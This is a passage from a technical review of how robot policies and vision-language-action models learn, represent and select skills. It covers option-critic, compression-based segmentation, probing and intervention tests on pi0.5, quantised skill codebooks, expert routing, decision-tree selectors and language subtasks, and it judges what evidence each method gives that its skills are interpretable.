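Some VLAs have little memory of this kind. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the input to π0.5 as camera images, readings of the robot's own position and an instruction. On that description, π0.5 carries only the unexecuted part of its action chunk from one step to the next, so the argument applies in full each time it computes a new chunk.

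### Option-critic and the two extremes

Learning options from reward can also produce either extreme that Fox and colleagues described, a single option that never ends or options that each last one step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both as ways option-critic, a well-known method of this kind, can degenerate.

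Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the internal policies, the termination conditions and *μ* together to maximise reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. The drift towards short options follows from the value of arriving in state *s*′ while option *o* is running:

*U*(*o*, *s*′) = (1 − *β*(*s*′)) · *Q*(*s*′, *o*) + *β*(*s*′) · *V*(*s*′)

*Q*(*s*′, *o*) is the value of continuing with *o*, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of letting *μ* choose again. The derivative of *U* with respect to *β*(*s*′) is *V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*′, *o*). If *μ* always takes the best option, *V* is the highest *Q* of any option, so the derivative is never negative. Training then raises the termination probability wherever another option has even a slightly higher value, and never lowers it. If continuing with grasp has a value of 0.80 and the best alternative has a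 value of 0.81, training raises the probability of ending grasp.

Bacon and colleagues observed this shrinking and explained that single actions are, in theory, enough to solve any Markov decision process. They subtracted a margin of 0.01 from the derivative, so that an option continues unless another is better by more than the margin. But if the margin is larger than every difference between options, training lowers *β* everywhere and the first option chosen never ends. The length of the options therefore depends partly on a number the designer picks. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets the margin as a deliberation cost, a penalty for switching. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains termination conditions for predictability, separately from reward, and reports that this kept the options from collapsing onto the same policy.

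Options trained to maximise reward can still look meaningful. Bacon and colleagues trained options in Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid world, and the options ended more often near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. When they trained two options on the video game Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

Ten years later, Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether the learned terminations contribute anything. They prove that if *μ* and the termination test read the same value estimates, the reward-maximising rule ends the option at every step. They then forced every option to end after each step and measured the expected number of steps to the goal in the four-room grid:

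| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced termination at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Adding options helped just as much when every option lasted only one step. The cause was poor exploration inside the options. In about 60% of states, a typical option had settled on a bad action that looked good by chance early in training. Adding options didn't fix this, but it reduced the chance that every option was stuck on a bad action in a given state from 59% to 4%. In a version of the task with reward only at the goal, restoring exploration halfway through training cut a single option's expected steps from 306.7 to 55.4.

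These results come from a small grid world, and Liu and Jing's neural-network experiments showed no consistent effect of learned termination. The grid-world results still show that a policy can benefit from having options without using them as skills.

### Criteria for choosing one decomposition

Since fit to the data can't select a decomposition, researchers add another criterion. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, propose the shortest description. Their method, LOVE, looks for skills that reproduce the demonstrations and also minimise

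code length = *n* × *H*

where *n* is the average number of skills per trajectory and *H* is the entropy of the skills, the average number of bits needed to name one. If the block-and-tray task uses four skills equally often, naming one takes 2 bits and the whole trajectory takes 4 × 2 = 8 bits. If every option lasts one step and there are eight equally common motor commands, the same trajectory takes 60 × 3 = 180 bits.

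The extra term made boundaries more accurate in a test on sequences of coloured frames, each made up of three-frame blocks of a single colour. A method that only maximises likelihood fitted the data about as well as LOVE, with a loss of 2868 against 2838, but its boundaries had an F1 of 0.82 against LOVE's 0.91.

The difference was much larger in a grid world where an agent fetches three objects in order. Jiang and colleagues compared the learned boundaries with a division into one segment per object:

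| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO's objective | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO's objective, skills at least three steps long | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO's perfect recall reflects a failure, because its options ended after every action and so marked every correct boundary along with many wrong ones. The comparison optimised DDO's objective with a different procedure from the one Fox and colleagues originally used. LOVE also needed a three-step minimum during training to avoid getting stuck with one-step skills.

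Minimising description length tends to lead to the opposite extreme, a single option that never ends. Its code length is zero because there is nothing to choose. LOVE allows this solution only if the option reproduces the data. In the grid world it couldn't, because the demonstrations omitted the instruction that named the next object, so the skill code had to supply that information. A VLA receives its instruction as input, so one flexible option could reproduce its behaviour with a code length of zero.

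Code length also doesn't account for the size of the skill library. Suppose a task consists of three objects drawn independently from ten types. Encoding it with one skill per object takes 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits. Using one skill per complete sequence takes log₂ 1000 bits, which is the same, but requires 1,000 skills instead of ten. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise only the length of the message, not the length of the model needed to decode it. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) addresses this by capping the number of skills, but the designer again has to choose the cap. Researchers have applied rate-distortion analysis, which examines a similar trade-off between code length and accuracy, to controllers inside sequence models.

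Downstream performance, meaning how quickly an agent learns new tasks with the skills, often doesn't match boundary accuracy. On new three-object tasks, DDO with the three-step minimum did about as well as LOVE, because its skills moved towards objects even though they stopped in seemingly random places. On five-object tasks with a reward for each object, DDO needed more than eight times as much experience as LOVE. When the only reward came at the end, LOVE alone succeeded. The benefit of skills also depends on the environment. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) found that LOVE's options cut the experience needed in one grid world to about 0.02% of the original amount, but only to 73% for a small Rubik's cube.

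If the aim is a description that people can follow, the most direct test of a decomposition is whether it agrees with human labels. But these labels vary with the annotation rule, and they describe only the motion, not how the policy produced it.

### What repeated fits and theorems can establish

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) show underdetermination in practice in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports work completed in 2021. They fitted options by maximum likelihood to demonstrations in a small crafting game, where an agent gathers wood and stone to make a hammer. To see how the agent used a set of four options, they trained it many times and compared 100 trajectories that completed the subtasks in the same order.

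The options had clear roles. One was running at the first step in nearly 60 of the 100 trajectories, two others handled alternative routes, and the fourth appeared mostly near the end. But when Vereecken and colleagues repeated the fitting with different random seeds, they got quite different options. They conclude from inspecting the trajectories that many option sets fit the demonstrations equally well, though they did not measure how far the sets differed. Still, an option can have a consistent, recognisable role in one fit and be absent from the next.

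Under stronger assumptions, the options can be recovered. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, prove that expectation-maximisation converges, with high probability, to a neighbourhood of the true option parameters. The proof requires regularity conditions and an expert whose policy has the assumed option structure. It is not known in advance whether an undivided network has that structure.

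A 2025 theorem on skill diversity could easily pass for a more general guarantee. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study a method in which an agent practises varied behaviours without reward. The algorithm draws a skill vector at random and gives it to the policy. A separate network *φ* turns each observation *x* into features, and training makes the change in features between consecutive observations point along the skill vector. The theorem states that the learned features are then a linear function of the true state:

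*φ*(*x*) = *A* · *s*

for some fixed matrix *A*. It assumes that the skill vectors span the state space, that each change of state corresponds to one skill, that these changes follow a particular distribution around the skill vector and are uniform overall, that different states give different observations, and that training reaches the best possible solution.

The theorem therefore identifies the state of the environment up to a linear map. In the block-and-tray task, the features could contain the positions of the hand and the block, perhaps mixed as sums and differences. The theorem doesn't identify the skills, which the algorithm drew and supplied itself. It also doesn't identify boundaries or termination conditions, so it can't establish where grasp ends. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Reizinger and colleagues accordingly tested how well a linear map could recover the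 state, but didn't test recovery of the skills.

### Three tests inside the policy

Researchers with access to a policy's activations can run further tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues define three, in order of increasing strength. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation vector at some layer for input *x*, and let *y*(*x*) be the quantity of interest, such as 1 if the robot is grasping and 0 if not. A linear probe estimates *y*(*x*) as *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, with *w* and *b* fitted to examples.

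The decoding test measures the average error on new examples of the same kind:

*R* = average of loss(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*))

A low error shows that the activations contain something correlated with *y*. For example, if every closed hand in the training data holds a block, a probe for "holding the block" may only be detecting closed fingers.

To rule out such shortcuts, the next test changes the input in a way that should change *y*. Write *T*(*x*) for the changed input, such as the same scene with the block missing from the closed fingers. Without retraining, the probe should now give the new value:

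*R*(*T*) = average of loss(*w* · *h*(*T*(*x*)) + *b*, *y*(*T*(*x*)))

Both tests concern what the activations contain. The policy might compute its actions without using that information. An intervention tests this by leaving the input alone and editing the activation until the probe's reading changes by the right amount:

*h*′ = *h*(*x*) + [(*y*(*T*(*x*)) − *y*(*x*)) / ‖*w*‖²] · *w*

The researcher then compares the policy's actions from *h*′ with its actions when the input is actually *T*(*x*). If they match, the edited direction affects the actions as its label implies.

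### Mediation and consistency

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, for driving models that write out their reasoning before acting. A model is mechanistically faithful if the observation affects the action only through the reasoning steps. If someone overwrites the step "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original decision by another route.

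For skills the definition needs one adjustment, because a robot can't grasp a block without observing where it is. Let *z* be the skill code. It mediates the choice of skill if

*P*(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *s*, history) = *π*(*a* | *s*, *z*′)

where "do" means that someone sets the code to *z*′, whatever the policy would have chosen. The state may still affect how the robot carries out the skill, but which skill it carries out must depend only on the code. With the fingers loosely round the block in the tray, changing the code from grasp to release should open them. If they stay closed, or only twitch, some other route is carrying the decision.

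This test can separate descriptions that behaviour alone can't. The construction with *f* specifies each option's actions only in that option's own states, but overwriting the code makes an option run in a state where it never would in an ordinary rollout. The test is informative only where the skills would produce different actions, so the researcher has to specify in advance what each skill should do there.

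Behavioural consistency is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness because it requires only that the label fits the action, for instance that the fingers close whenever the label is "grasp". Foutter and colleagues prove that, given perfect judgements of consistency, every mechanistically faithful policy passes such checks, but a policy can also pass them without being mechanistically faithful. For example, an engineer could add to a VLA an output that labels the current skill from the camera images. The labels could always be correct even though removing the output would not change the robot's actions.

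### Necessity, sufficiency and other controls

An intervention can test two different things. A skill code is sufficient if writing it into the activations makes the policy run that skill. It is necessary if removing it prevents the policy from running the skill when it otherwise would. With a linear probe, one way to remove the information is to set the reading to its average value:

*h*′ = *h* − [*w* · (*h* − *h̄*) / ‖*w*‖²] · *w*

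where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose a policy stores "grasp" in two places and either copy can start the skill. Each copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other still works after one is gone. Conversely, a signal that enables the finger motors may be necessary for grasping without having any part in the decision to grasp.

As a control for decoding, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels across activations and trains the same kind of probe again. If the new probe does almost as well, the original score reflects the probe's ability to memorise. A large gap between the two scores is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the policy uses it.

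The corresponding control for interventions is to repeat the edit along random directions, keeping its length the same. Any large enough change to a network's activations will disturb its actions, so a robot that drops the block after an edit may simply have malfunctioned. The activation vectors in π0.5's backbone have 2,048 components, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to *w* (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.02). A random edit therefore moves the activation just as far as an edit along *w* but barely changes the probe's reading. An effect specific to the skill should be larger along *w* and should match the actions predicted for that skill.

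### Task progress in π0.5

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their three tests to task progress, which they define as the fraction of the trajectory remaining, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. At step 24 of the 60-step block-and-tray trajectory, it would be 0.6. A policy could use progress to decide when to end a skill, so the same tests apply even though progress isn't itself a skill. The experiments used π0.5 fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks.

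Progress passes the decoding test. The probe at layer 0, the start of the language part of the backbone, reached an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse, even when Bhardwaj and colleagues used larger, nonlinear ones. In another control on one task, a linear probe reached 0.81 from the model's activations but failed completely on raw observations.

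For the changed-input test, Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", while the images still showed the robot fetching the pear. The layer-0 probe should then have shown almost no progress on the new task, but its reading barely changed. They then trained a new probe at layer 10 and included examples with swapped instructions, labelled as having the whole task still to do. This probe responded to the swap, but its *R*² on the original instructions was only 0.33.

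Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as a pass, but it is weaker than the test they defined, which allows no retraining. The labels are also approximate, which the researchers acknowledge. A probe could fit these labels by detecting that the noun doesn't match the robot's movements, without measuring progress on the new task.

The policy's behaviour complicates the result further. When Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the noun in a fruit-picking instruction, the policy still went for the original fruit in all ten episodes. Its progress towards that fruit hadn't changed, so the layer-0 probe's steady reading fits the behaviour better than the layer-10 probe's jump. The layer-10 probe seems to detect a change in the instruction that doesn't affect the policy's actions. Whether a reading is correct therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to measure progress on the task the robot was given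 or on the task it is carrying out.

Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the layer-0 activations to advance the progress reading by a fifth of a trajectory, which would be from step 20 to step 32 in the block-and-tray task. They made five injections in each of five demonstrations and compared the resulting actions with the demonstrator's actions at the later moment. The edited policy's actions stayed far from the demonstrator's, and probes at later layers showed no change in progress. They conclude that progress is not steerable.

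One reply, which the experiment gives considerable support, is that failure along a single linear direction doesn't show that the policy ignores progress. The change vanished after layer 0, so the later layers may never have received a different progress signal. They could have recomputed progress from the rest of the activations, which still encoded the original images. Matching the step-32 action was also a demanding target. The arm has moved by then, so a policy that uses both progress and arm position shouldn't produce that action while its images still show the arm at step 20.

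The best direction for reading a quantity can also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two components, *h*₁ = progress + lighting and *h*₂ = lighting. The probe *w* = (1, −1) reads progress perfectly because the lighting cancels. A real increase of 0.2 in progress would add 0.2 to *h*₁ and leave *h*₂ unchanged. An edit along *w* that raises the probe's reading by 0.2 instead adds 0.1 to *h*₁ and subtracts 0.1 from *h*₂. A later layer that reads only *h*₁ then receives half the intended change, and one that reads *h*₂ receives a false change in lighting.

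Bhardwaj and colleagues call the negative result narrow because they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit. They did not inject the layer-10 direction, the one that responded to the instruction, or compare their edit with random directions. The policy may therefore use progress in a way this experiment could not detect, but showing that it does would require a successful intervention, which this experiment did not provide.

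A progress probe can help monitor a robot even if the policy doesn't use progress to choose its actions, because the probe's estimate stalls when the robot does. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise an alarm when the layer-0 probe's estimate of the remaining work is much higher than the elapsed time implies. They tested this alarm on rollouts with blurred, noisy, recoloured or partly blocked images. It separated disturbed episodes from normal ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The better of two detectors trained on examples of other disturbances scored 0.89.

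## Policies with a skill choice built in

Engineers can build the skill choice into the policy so that researchers don't have to guess where to look for skills, as they do with an undivided network. One part, the selector, takes the observation and outputs a skill code, usually a whole number from 1 to *K*. A low-level network then takes the observation and the code and outputs motor commands. In option theory, the selector corresponds to *μ* and the low-level network to the internal policies, *π*(*a* | *s*, *k*). Because the code has a known location, anyone with access to the policy can read it at every step or overwrite it.

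### From a segment to a code and back

A designer can write the list of skills by hand, but many of these policies learn it from demonstrations through vector quantisation. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkillTree*, apply it to segments of ten steps:

1. An encoder network turns the ten states and ten actions into a single vector, *z*.
2. The algorithm compares *z* with a codebook, a table of *K* learned vectors, and picks the nearest entry: *k* = argmin ‖*z* − *e*ⱼ‖ over all entries *e*ⱼ.
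3. A decoder network receives the state and the entry *e*ₖ, and outputs the motor command for each step.

Suppose the codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder turns steps 21 to 30 of the block-and-tray trajectory into (0.2, 0.9). The squared distances to the entries are 1.45, 0.05 and 2.25, so the segment gets code 2. The decoder receives (0, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.9), so it loses whatever distinguished this segment from others with the same code, unless the state supplies it. Like a fixed-length action chunk, the segment also mixes skills, with four steps of reach and six of grasp.

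Training minimises

Σ ‖*π*(*s*ₜ, *e*ₖ) − *a*ₜ‖² + ‖sg[*z*] − *e*ₖ‖² + *η*‖*z* − sg[*e*ₖ]‖²

where sg marks a value that training treats as fixed and *η* is a weight. The sum over the steps teaches the decoder to reproduce the demonstrated commands. The middle term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the last term moves the encoder's output towards the entry.

Like CompILE's boundary network, the encoder needs actions that the robot has not taken yet. So when the decoder is used as the low-level policy, a selector that uses only the current observation has to replace the encoder.

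### Codebook collapse

Training updates a codebook entry only when it is the nearest entry to some segment. An entry that starts far from every segment may never improve, and training can end with nearly all segments sharing a few codes, a failure called codebook collapse. If only one code remains in use, the policy is a flat policy with a constant extra input.

Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure collapse from *p*ₖ, the share of segments with code *k*:

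usage = (1/*K*) · exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

With 16 codes, the score is 1 if all are equally common, 0.25 if four codes share the segments equally, and 1/16 if only one remains. To avoid collapse, Kilic and colleagues use finite scalar quantisation, which limits each component of the encoder's output to a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels. Two components with four levels each give 16 codes. The codes are points on a fixed grid, so none can drift too far from the encoder's outputs to be used. On three maze tasks, this method scored between 0.79 and 0.90, higher than vector quantisation on each.

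Zhu and colleagues instead add a loss term that pushes codebook entries apart. But neither using all entries equally often nor keeping them far apart ensures that the low-level network behaves differently for different codes.

### What followed VQ-BeT, QueST and PRISE

Three methods from 2024 made learned codes popular in robot imitation. VQ-BeT quantises a chunk of actions, then quantises the remaining error with a second codebook. QueST uses finite scalar quantisation on longer chunks. PRISE looks for recurring sequences of codes, much as a language model's tokenizer merges letters into word fragments.

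One line of successors aims to let a VLA output actions the way it outputs words. *CAP* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) places FAST, VQ-VLA, FASTer and OAT in this group. Its own experiments turn eight actions into eight tokens with 128 possible values each, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ different chunks. A single token is too small a unit to call a skill.

Chen and colleagues also found that policies usually discard useful information about the codes. A standard policy treats tokens 7 and 8 as unrelated labels, even if their codebook entries are close together and produce similar motions. With the tokeniser unchanged, scoring each token by its distance in the codebook raised success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 51.4% to 74.2% for one type of quantiser.

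Other successors keep the vocabulary small enough for a person to inspect, and these are the designs that present their codes as skills.

### What the architecture guarantees

For a given state, the probability of an action is

*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σₖ *μ*(*k* | *s*) · *π*(*a* | *s*, *k*)

The architecture guarantees that the code is an input to the low-level network. It does not guarantee that the input makes any difference. Suppose there are two codes, and *π*(*a* | *s*, 1) = *π*(*a* | *s*, 2) for every state and action. Then

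*P*(*a* | *s*) = [*μ*(1 | *s*) + *μ*(2 | *s*)] · *π*(*a* | *s*, 1) = *π*(*a* | *s*, 1)

because the selector's probabilities add up to 1. The selector has dropped out, and the codes are idle. It could still output code 1 throughout reach and code 2 throughout grasp, so a plot of the codes over time would match human labels perfectly. The usage score could be perfect too. Overwriting the code would change nothing.

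Training can produce codes that have no effect on the robot's behavior because the loss rewards only correct motor commands. If demonstrators always did the same thing in the same state, the network can learn the commands from the state alone. The code helps when the state doesn't determine the action, for example when some demonstrators grasp the block from above and others from the side. The network may then use the two codes for the two kinds of grasp, even if an engineer who watched a few rollouts has named the codes "reach" and "grasp".

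The policy may also make its decision outside the selector. If one code covers reaching for either of two blocks, the low-level network can choose the block, since it receives the camera image. Li, Blank and colleagues (2026) point to two designs in which a learned correction can overwrite the selected code, in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*

The mediation test, which overwrites the code while holding the observation fixed, is easy to run on these policies, at least in simulation, but few of the papers that call their codes interpretable include it.

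### A fixed script of skills

LOKI, the method that Zhu and colleagues applied to 71 kitchen demonstrations, has no learned selector. The demonstrations cover three tasks, each with four subtasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. LOKI starts by quantising single steps instead of segments. During training, it matches each step only to codebook entries relevant to that step's task. Movements that occur in only one task end up near that task's entry, while movements shared by several tasks lie between entries.

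LOKI then converts the distances into probabilities,

*p*(*k*) ∝ exp(−‖*z* − *e*ₖ‖²)

and computes their entropy. With three entries at squared distances of 0.1, 4 and 4, the entropy is about 0.19. With three equal distances it is 1.10. A large shift in entropy marks a boundary. The kettle stretch stands out in these data because only one of the three tasks includes it. If every task had included the kettle, the same arm movement would presumably have counted as shared. At this stage a code therefore represents how specific a movement is to a task, which is not what a person would mean by "move the kettle".

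After further splitting and merging, LOKI gives each segment a skill number and trains one low-level network on the state and that number. To act, the robot follows a fixed list of skills for the task and moves to the next one when a termination classifier fires. The classifier found skill boundaries to within four steps with 93.7% accuracy. Unlike the termination condition of an ordinary option, it receives only the state, not the skill. In the block-and-tray task, "the fingers hold the block" should end grasp but not carry, and such a classifier cannot distinguish the two cases.

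Zhu and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with plots. One shows entropy rising and falling with the true subtasks. Another is a two-dimensional projection of the segments' embeddings, in which opening the microwave lies near opening a hinged cabinet. Both tasks involve rotating the arm. These plots describe the segmentation, but they don't show what the low-level network does with a skill number. A version of the policy that received continuous embeddings instead of skill numbers had a slightly higher prediction error (7.76 against 6.94), although the paper's text describes it as lower. The experiments section includes no rollout success rates and no test in which the researchers change the skill.

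### Experts chosen by skill meaning

*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) uses skills to decide which parts of a network run. The policy, SMoDP, is a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several subnetworks (the experts) and a router that activates a few of them. An earlier policy, MoDE, chooses experts by how much noise remains in the action chunk it is generating. Deng and colleagues argue that this can scatter a shared behaviour such as grasping across unrelated experts.

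SMoDP works as follows:

1. Before training, a vision-language model divides each demonstration into stretches and labels them with a verb and a noun, such as "pick up red cup".
2. A small predictor learns to turn the camera images and instruction into a skill vector close to the text embedding of the current label.
3. In each of six layers, the router uses this vector to activate two of four experts. All ten actions in a chunk share the same two.
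4. An additional loss rewards the router for treating skills with similar labels alike.

SMoDP succeeded in 97.0% of trials on 90 simulated tasks, and in 94.6% when Deng and colleagues removed the losses that align the predictor and router with the labels. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, SMoDP averaged 91.25%, compared with 47.5% for MoDE.

Routing is soft, because a layer's output is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs:

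output = *g*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*h*)

As the robot finishes approaching a mug, the skill vector gradually becomes less similar to "approach mug" and more similar to "pick up mug", with the two similarities about equal near the transition. Deng and colleagues consider this realistic, since people also begin to grasp before they finish reaching. But it means that there is no step where one option ends and another starts, so an observer who wants a boundary must choose a threshold.

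One expert does not correspond to one skill either. Two experts run in every layer, even in the middle of a grasp. Each of the six layers has six possible pairs, which gives 46,656 combinations, so a skill is at best a pattern across 24 experts. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (2026) makes its gates "sticky" over time, which should reduce switching but does not by itself give an expert a meaning.

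The interpretability evidence for SMoDP consists of heat maps and a correlation. Skills with similar labels activate similar experts, both on the training tasks and after transfer to new ones, but the additional loss trains the router to do this, so the correlation mainly confirms that training worked. One heat map shows the same experts active in the same phases of two tasks, but Deng and colleagues drew the phase boundaries by looking at the routing patterns, so this evidence is circular.

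In a single training run, replacing half of the labels at random lowered success only from 96.9% to 95.1%, and moving half of the boundaries by ten steps lowered it to 96.1%. Deng and colleagues present this as robustness to bad labels. It also means that high success is not evidence that the skill vectors have the meanings their labels give them. Language does contribute something, since replacing the descriptions with phase numbers reduced success from 79.9% to 76.2% when there were only five demonstrations per task.

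In another experiment, Deng and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the predictor and router, which contain 3.4% of the parameters. With ten demonstrations of each new task, success reached 84.0%, compared with 50.9% for a MoDE model with a similar number of trainable parameters. The experts can therefore be reused, but the experiment does not show what any of them does.

A more informative test would replace the vector for "pick up mug" with the one for "place on plate" and keep the images the same. The skill vector affects the actions through both the router and the attention layers, so a researcher would also need to change the vector in the router alone to find out whether the choice of experts matters.

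### Selectors that people can read

SkillTree makes the skill selector readable. It learns a codebook of 8 or 16 skills, then freezes the low-level network and uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree that chooses a skill every ten steps. Each node sends the state *s* left with probability *σ*(*w* · *s* + *b*), where *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability varies smoothly with *w* and *b*, so gradient methods can adjust them. Wen and colleagues then run the trained policy and fit an ordinary decision tree to its choices, with a single yes-or-no threshold at each node.

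They counted the average number of subtasks each policy completed in simulated environments. In the kitchen and CALVIN, a tabletop with a drawer, slider and lights, the maximum was four:

| Policy | Kitchen | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural selector, continuous skills | 3.08 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Neural selector, discrete skills | 2.97 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| SkillTree, 64 leaves | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
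| Decision tree that outputs motor commands, 949–998 leaves | 2.11 | 1.02 | 0.00 |

Filtering out the least successful rollouts before fitting the final tree raised the scores in the SkillTree row. Without the filter, SkillTree completed 3.06, 2.42 and 2.00 subtasks. The tree over motor commands needed far more leaves and still did worse, which supports the idea that skills make a readable selector practical. In the kitchen, even a tree with three levels completed 3.03 subtasks. That tree has eight leaves, so it can use at most half of the 16 skills.

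A typical node in that tree tests whether a particular joint coordinate exceeds 1.31. People can follow such a rule exactly, but it leads only to a number such as "skill 11". The skill's behavior depends on the low-level network. The codebook also keeps changing while the tree learns, so a description of skill 11 based on the original segments could be out of date.

To find out what the skills do, Wen and colleagues forced the policy to use one skill for whole episodes and recorded how often it completed each of seven subtasks. This intervention is a stronger kind of evidence than LOKI's plots or SMoDP's correlation. Different skills favoured different subtasks, so at least some of the codes affect behaviour. But the robot soon reaches different states under different skills, and the comparison then mixes the effects of code and state. If one fixed skill can complete several subtasks, the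 low-level network must also help determine which subtask the robot performs. A second figure shows the same code repeating while the robot works on a subtask, but it plots only one episode.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) replaces joint coordinates with named concepts. A network estimates from a camera image whether, for example, bread is inside the microwave, and a tree uses these estimates to choose from a predefined set of skills. The score is the share of an episode that passes before the first wrong skill choice. On a bread-heating task, ConceptTree scored 84.6%, compared with 68.0% for a vision-language model that chose skills directly. On a harder coffee-making task, the scores were 37.1% and 5.5%.

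In one error, the estimate for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, and the tree chose to open the microwave. When the researchers set the estimate to 1 and left the observation unchanged, the tree correctly chose to close the microwave. This is a clean intervention on the selector, but it is a single example, and its success follows from the design because the tree's only inputs are the concepts. It does not test whether the low-level controller carries out "close microwave" when that skill is selected. The concept names also need checking, because the estimates are trained to help predict the skill as well as to be accurate.

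ConceptTree's skills have meanings because people defined them in advance. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each skill its own reward during training and uses readable rules to choose between skills in video games. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents trained without these rewards mostly learned to shoot enemies, while agents trained with them learned the intended skills more evenly.

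### Changing the skill from the same state

Kilic and colleagues come closest to directly swapping learned codes. They place a simulated robot in one of five states, run the low-level controller with one code for a fixed number of steps, and repeat this from the same state with other codes. The paths go in different directions and end near the positions that the model predicted, so the codes do affect the robot's movement, at least from those states. The results are plots of movement through mazes, without a score, so they don't establish how often a code fails or whether the method would separate grasping from releasing.

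The codes have distinct effects partly because Kilic and colleagues train their decoder to predict where the robot will be after the chunk, whereas SkillTree's decoder reproduces the motor commands. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, a policy with these codes reached the goal in 72% of attempts, compared with 21% for codes trained to reproduce commands. The command-trained codes used much of their capacity on details of leg movement and mostly produced similar displacements. A code learned from effects represents an outcome, so it is closer to a subgoal than to a full option.

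Li and colleagues measured how changing the selected motion affects task success. They start with a trained policy that has no skills and add a library of 256 short motions from demonstrations. For each action chunk the policy predicts, their method finds the nearest motion in the library, corrects it towards the prediction within a fixed limit, and executes the result. Across 13 combinations of policy and benchmark, this changed success by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

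They then forced the method to use the wrong motion. The policy ACT succeeds in about 79% of trials on LIBERO's 90-task set. Using the fifth-nearest motion instead of the nearest lowered its success rate by 18.9 percentage points, and using a random one lowered it by 68.7. The correction could not make up for a bad choice, so the selected motion matters. No individual motion is necessary, though. Removing five heavily used ones made no measurable difference, because similar motions took their place.

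In this arrangement, the underlying policy first predicts a complete movement, and the selector then picks the closest match from the library. The gripper command bypasses the library, so the policy alone determines when the fingers close. A log of selected motions would accurately record where the hand was sent, but it would not show why, and it would omit the closing of the fingers, which defines a grasp.

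Li and colleagues also trained selectors that choose a motion directly from the observation, as SkillTree does, and tested three of them. When the original policy still positioned and corrected the chosen motions, success fell by at most 0.9 points. When the selectors had to position and correct the motions themselves, success fell by a further 12.1 points for ACT and 10.3 for Diffusion Policy, but did not fall further for the third selector. An engineer who read only the sequence of chosen skills would therefore miss the cause of most of the additional failures with the ACT and Diffusion Policy selectors. QueST does not allow the effects of choosing and executing motions to be separated in this way, because its codes become motions only through a learned decoder, and either the codes or the decoder could cause a failure.

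## Subtasks the policy states in words

Some policies state subtasks in words rather than in learned codes such as "skill 11", which people can only interpret by running experiments. Before moving, the policy writes a phrase such as "pick up the block", and the network that produces the motor commands receives it as an input. An engineer can read the phrase or replace it with another, but reading it doesn't reveal whether the motor commands depend on it.

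### High-level models that issue instructions

*π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA that first infers the current subtask in words and then predicts actions based on it. (Bhardwaj and colleagues, who looked for task progress inside π0.5, list no written subtask among its inputs, so their results don't bear on this text.)

Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two models. The low-level model receives both the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A high-level model with the same architecture writes the subtask based on the camera images, the task and the earlier subtasks, though a person can also supply it. The high-level model acts as *μ*, and the subtask phrase is the skill code. The low-level model needs no termination condition, because a subtask ends when a new phrase replaces the old one.

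Ai and colleagues point out that a subtask phrase such as "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so they add pictures of the desired near future, which an image-generating model produces from the same text. The text can then affect the actions directly or through the pictures. Changing the text but keeping the old pictures would test only the direct effect.

During training, Ai and colleagues randomly omit parts of the prompt so that the policy can work with any subset of them. The low-level model therefore also learns to act without a subtask, and it may still rely on that ability when a subtask is present.

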